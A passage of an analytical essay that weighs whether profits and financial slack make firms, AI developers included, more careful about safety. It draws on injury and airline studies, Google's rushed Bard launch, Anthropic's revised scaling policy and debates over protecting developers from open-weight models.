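Money at the top of a company may also never reach the people who need it. Safety specialists repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that budgets got in the way of their work. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 employees, and the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs. BP was one of the world's largest oil companies and could easily have afforded the replacement. Google's reviewers were also overstretched before Bard's launch, despite the company's profits.

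Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer parallel to Bard because Boeing was also responding to a rival. Boeing was profitable when it launched the aircraft in 2011, nine months after Airbus launched the competing A320neo. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and an automatic control system contributed to both crashes. This is a single case, well known because it ended so badly, so we can't infer from it how often rich firms under threat cut corners or how much Boeing's money helped in other ways.

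### Companies that just meet the forecast

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel studied financial pressure on firms that were not necessarily poor. Analysts publish forecasts of a company's profit per share, and the share price may fall sharply if the company misses one even slightly. eBay's shares, for example, fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent (Caskey and Ozel, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

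UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of more than 35,000 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 868 firms. The researchers sorted the firms by how close their profits came to forecasts. About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that just met or narrowly beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. The difference is about 12%, or between 5% and 15% after the researchers allowed for other factors.

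Firms that narrowly beat their forecasts had more injuries than firms that missed them, which suggests that a shortage of money isn't the whole problem. A company can earn billions and still be one cent short of a forecast, and its managers may then cut spending on training or make people work faster. Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to both.

Airlines seem to behave similarly. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's simpler pattern, in which more profit means fewer accidents, though the two studies cover different periods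 and the types of airline they cover only partly overlap.

Google's 100-day deadline for Bard was a different kind of target, but it may have had a similar effect. Anyone could see whether the team met the deadline, while few people outside Google could tell what the team had left untested.

Caskey and Ozel also found that the link between the pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, since governments often refuse to deal with unsafe suppliers. In each case, somebody made carelessness more expensive for the firm or harder for it to ignore.

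### Enough, necessary or merely helpful?

People who say that slack makes firms careful may mean three different things.

| Claim | What would count against it | Do Bard and Bing Chat count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slack is enough: a firm with plenty of money will be careful | A rich firm that cut corners | Yes |
| Slack is necessary: a firm without it can't be careful | A careful firm that was short of money | No, because both firms were rich |
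| Slack helps: a firm takes more care than it would with less money | Firms with more money taking no more care, other things being equal | No, because nobody knows what a poorer Google or Microsoft would have done |

One clear counterexample refutes the claim that slack is enough to make a firm careful, and Bard is one. Bing Chat adds less evidence than a second case normally would, because Google and Microsoft were watching each other and presented their chatbots a day apart. Microsoft's steps in the summer and autumn of 2022 are more independent evidence, since Google was still keeping LaMDA from the public.

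Other cases contradict the claim that firms need financial slack to be careful. OpenAI had promised to spend far more than it earned, but it twice paused training in 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026, when it was still approaching its first operating profit. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that Anthropic told investors in May to expect a second-quarter operating profit of about $559m on revenue of $10.9bn, a margin of about 5%, compared with Alphabet's 26% in the year ChatGPT appeared.

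But investors were eager to fund both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither was really poor. The small airlines Rose studied are a better example. On average they made an operating loss of almost 1% of revenue in the early 1980s and still had to meet federal safety standards, which shows that the law can demand a good deal of care from a firm that makes no profit.

The claim that slack *helps* is the most believable of the three. Rose's results, Cohn and Wardlaw's results, and the mines that became safer when they got more cash all support it. But the effects were mostly around a tenth or less, they were strongest at weaker firms, and a chance to earn more could outweigh them. The evidence supports expecting extra money to make Google a little more careful, but not expecting it to stop Google from racing OpenAI.

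### Does a threatened firm have any slack?

A defender of the idea that profit makes firms more careful could reply that Google only seemed to have slack in December 2022. It had enough cash for years, but cash would not bring back any users who left for good. On this view, a firm has slack only if it can wait without losing something it can't recover.

Google could easily afford a temporary loss of revenue but not a large permanent one, and its managers could not know which to expect from ChatGPT. They may have overestimated the danger, since Google's search business kept growing.

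The reply can easily become circular, though. If we decide that a firm had no real slack just because it hurried, no hurried launch could count against the slack view. To test the claim, a defender would have to estimate a firm's lead time before looking at what the firm did, perhaps from how close its rivals' best models were.

The reply does fairly well by that measure. Google waited while no rival had a popular chatbot and hurried once one did. Microsoft fits less well, because nothing threatened its small search business in the summer of 2022. But it knew that OpenAI's models were improving and may have thought that Google could answer them quickly, so perhaps it expected a short head start. OpenAI doesn't fit, because it had close rivals in September 2026 and still shelved a model for fear of the consequences of releasing it.

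So lead time explains more of these decisions than money does. Defenders of the slack view who accept this must count lead time as slack, along with profit, cash and easy borrowing. That changes the view a great deal, because all AI developers can become richer in the same year, but they can't all be six months ahead of one another. If firms are careful only when they have a comfortable lead, we should expect at most one careful firm, with the rest hurrying to catch up.

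A rich firm can try to buy lead time, as Microsoft did when it invested in OpenAI, but Microsoft used its head start to launch sooner rather than to test for longer. Its rivals could also spend money to catch up. By 2026, few developers still had much of a lead. Silicon Continent describes the gap between the best models as small, and Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes developers whose competitors catch up before they can "catch their breath".

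### Anthropic's changed pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The pledge did not depend on what other companies were doing.

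Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that pledge with promises that do depend on the company's rivals. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do this only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
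- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed to do so.
- If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promises to delay depend on whether it has a lead or its rivals are careful, not on its profits or cash. It mentions cost only in its promise about copying a safeguard, and that promise does not commit it to waiting.

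Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies this as the company's main justification. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

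A company that drops an expensive promise has an interest in blaming its competitors. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It did not define a "significant lead", so the people who would lose money by waiting will also decide whether the lead is big enough. These problems make the policy a weaker safeguard, but it is still quite strong evidence of how managers at a leading AI company think about delay, because they had to write down when they would wait.

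The timing is at least awkward for the view that money matters most. Anthropic made its unconditional promise when it was much smaller, and dropped it when its revenue was growing extremely fast. A defender of that view can point out that Anthropic had not yet made an operating profit in February 2026. But the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), issued just after the quarter in which it expected to make one, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

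A company can also be more careful than it has promised to be. Anthropic, for example, put off training its next model in November 2026 even though it had given up its pledge to pause.

### Would protecting developers' profits make them careful?

If profit makes firms a little more careful, a government might protect AI developers' profits, most obviously by restricting open-weight models, and hope they spend some of the money on safety. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning American policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this could lead to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect large companies from competition in the name of safety.

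The companies give reasons other than profit. Amodei argues that a developer can't revoke access to an open model or update its safeguards once people have downloaded it. OpenAI is also less hostile to open models than the headline suggests. A spokesperson told Axios that China's progress with open models was "not an argument against openness", and Astral Codex Ten lists OpenAI among the companies that supported an open letter in favour of such models.

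Restricting open models would itself take a law. The question is whether developers whose profits are protected would then be careful without outside audits, an agreement with their rivals or further safety laws.

Supporters of protection can cite evidence that extra cash reduces injuries, especially at firms under financial strain. A developer with a 5% margin and enormous bills for computing power may be such a firm. If protection also kept free models from matching its product for two years, the developer would lose little by testing for another six weeks. Firms that do not have to compete on price may also compete on quality instead. In a review of research on airline safety, Rose notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board suppressed price competition between American airlines, which led them to compete on service. When the government deregulated the industry, people feared that the airlines'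 good safety record had depended on this protection.

Rose's own data do not support that fear. She found no increase in accident risk after deregulation in 1978. The airlines lost their protection from price competition, but the FAA kept enforcing its safety rules. This suggests that a government can keep an industry safe without guaranteeing its profits. Lower profits may still have made individual airlines less safe, however, and one industry's experience can't settle the matter for AI.

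Opponents can also point out that free models did not cause the rush of early 2023. Google feared OpenAI and Microsoft, which kept their best models closed. If the government had banned every open-weight model that winter, Google would have had the same reason to release Bard. In 2026 the leading closed developers were still months apart, so a ban would leave them racing one another for a more valuable market. In the worked example of the threatened firm, doubling the profits at stake made an early launch more attractive. American mines also had more injuries when metal prices rose.

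A company protected from competition would not have to spend its extra profit on testing. Alphabet spent $59bn buying back its own shares in the year before Bard's launch. Regulators can also delay a launch without making the company more profitable, as Ireland's data regulator did when it held up Bard in Europe for about a month.

Protection would have other drawbacks. Krikorian argues that the power to revoke access works only on a lab's own customers, while many of the companies that publish the strongest open models are outside Washington's reach. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. Some of that research may help make AI safer.

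Protecting profits would probably pay for some extra testing at the developers with the least money, but very little at a company like Google. It might do more by extending the leaders' advantage over open models, though each leader would still have to worry about the others.

Anthropic has promised to delay models under certain conditions, and doubling its profits would bring none of those conditions closer to being met. But if outside auditors could establish that every rival had made a strong case for its models' safety, Anthropic would have to delay any highly capable model that fell short of the same standard. Anthropic wrote that the best approach is likely to be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their arguments for safety.

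In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require developers to get independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and publish the findings. The state's attorney general could sue developers that did not comply. According to Axios, OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. The two companies agreed about the dangers of open models, which compete with both of them, but disagreed about how closely outsiders should check their own models.

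A government could protect the profits of only those developers that pass an outside audit. A company that cut corners would then risk losing those profits, much as an unsafe supplier risks losing its government contracts. This would still need an auditor whom the company could not overrule. A binding rule or an agreement among rivals could also give all the developers more time at once, which profit can't do.
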